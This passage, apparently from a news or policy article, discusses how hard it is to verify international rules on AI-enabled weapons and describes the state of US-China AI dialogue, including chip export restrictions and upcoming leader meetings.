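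Rules on AI-enabled weapons would be very difficult to monitor, even with goodwill. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of such rules as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of serious work, well below their rating for rules on data centres. An inspector might find that a weapon's software requires human approval, but the owner could remove that requirement with an update after the inspector left.

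It is unclear whether officials held a separate round of the AI dialogue in November. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could support. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
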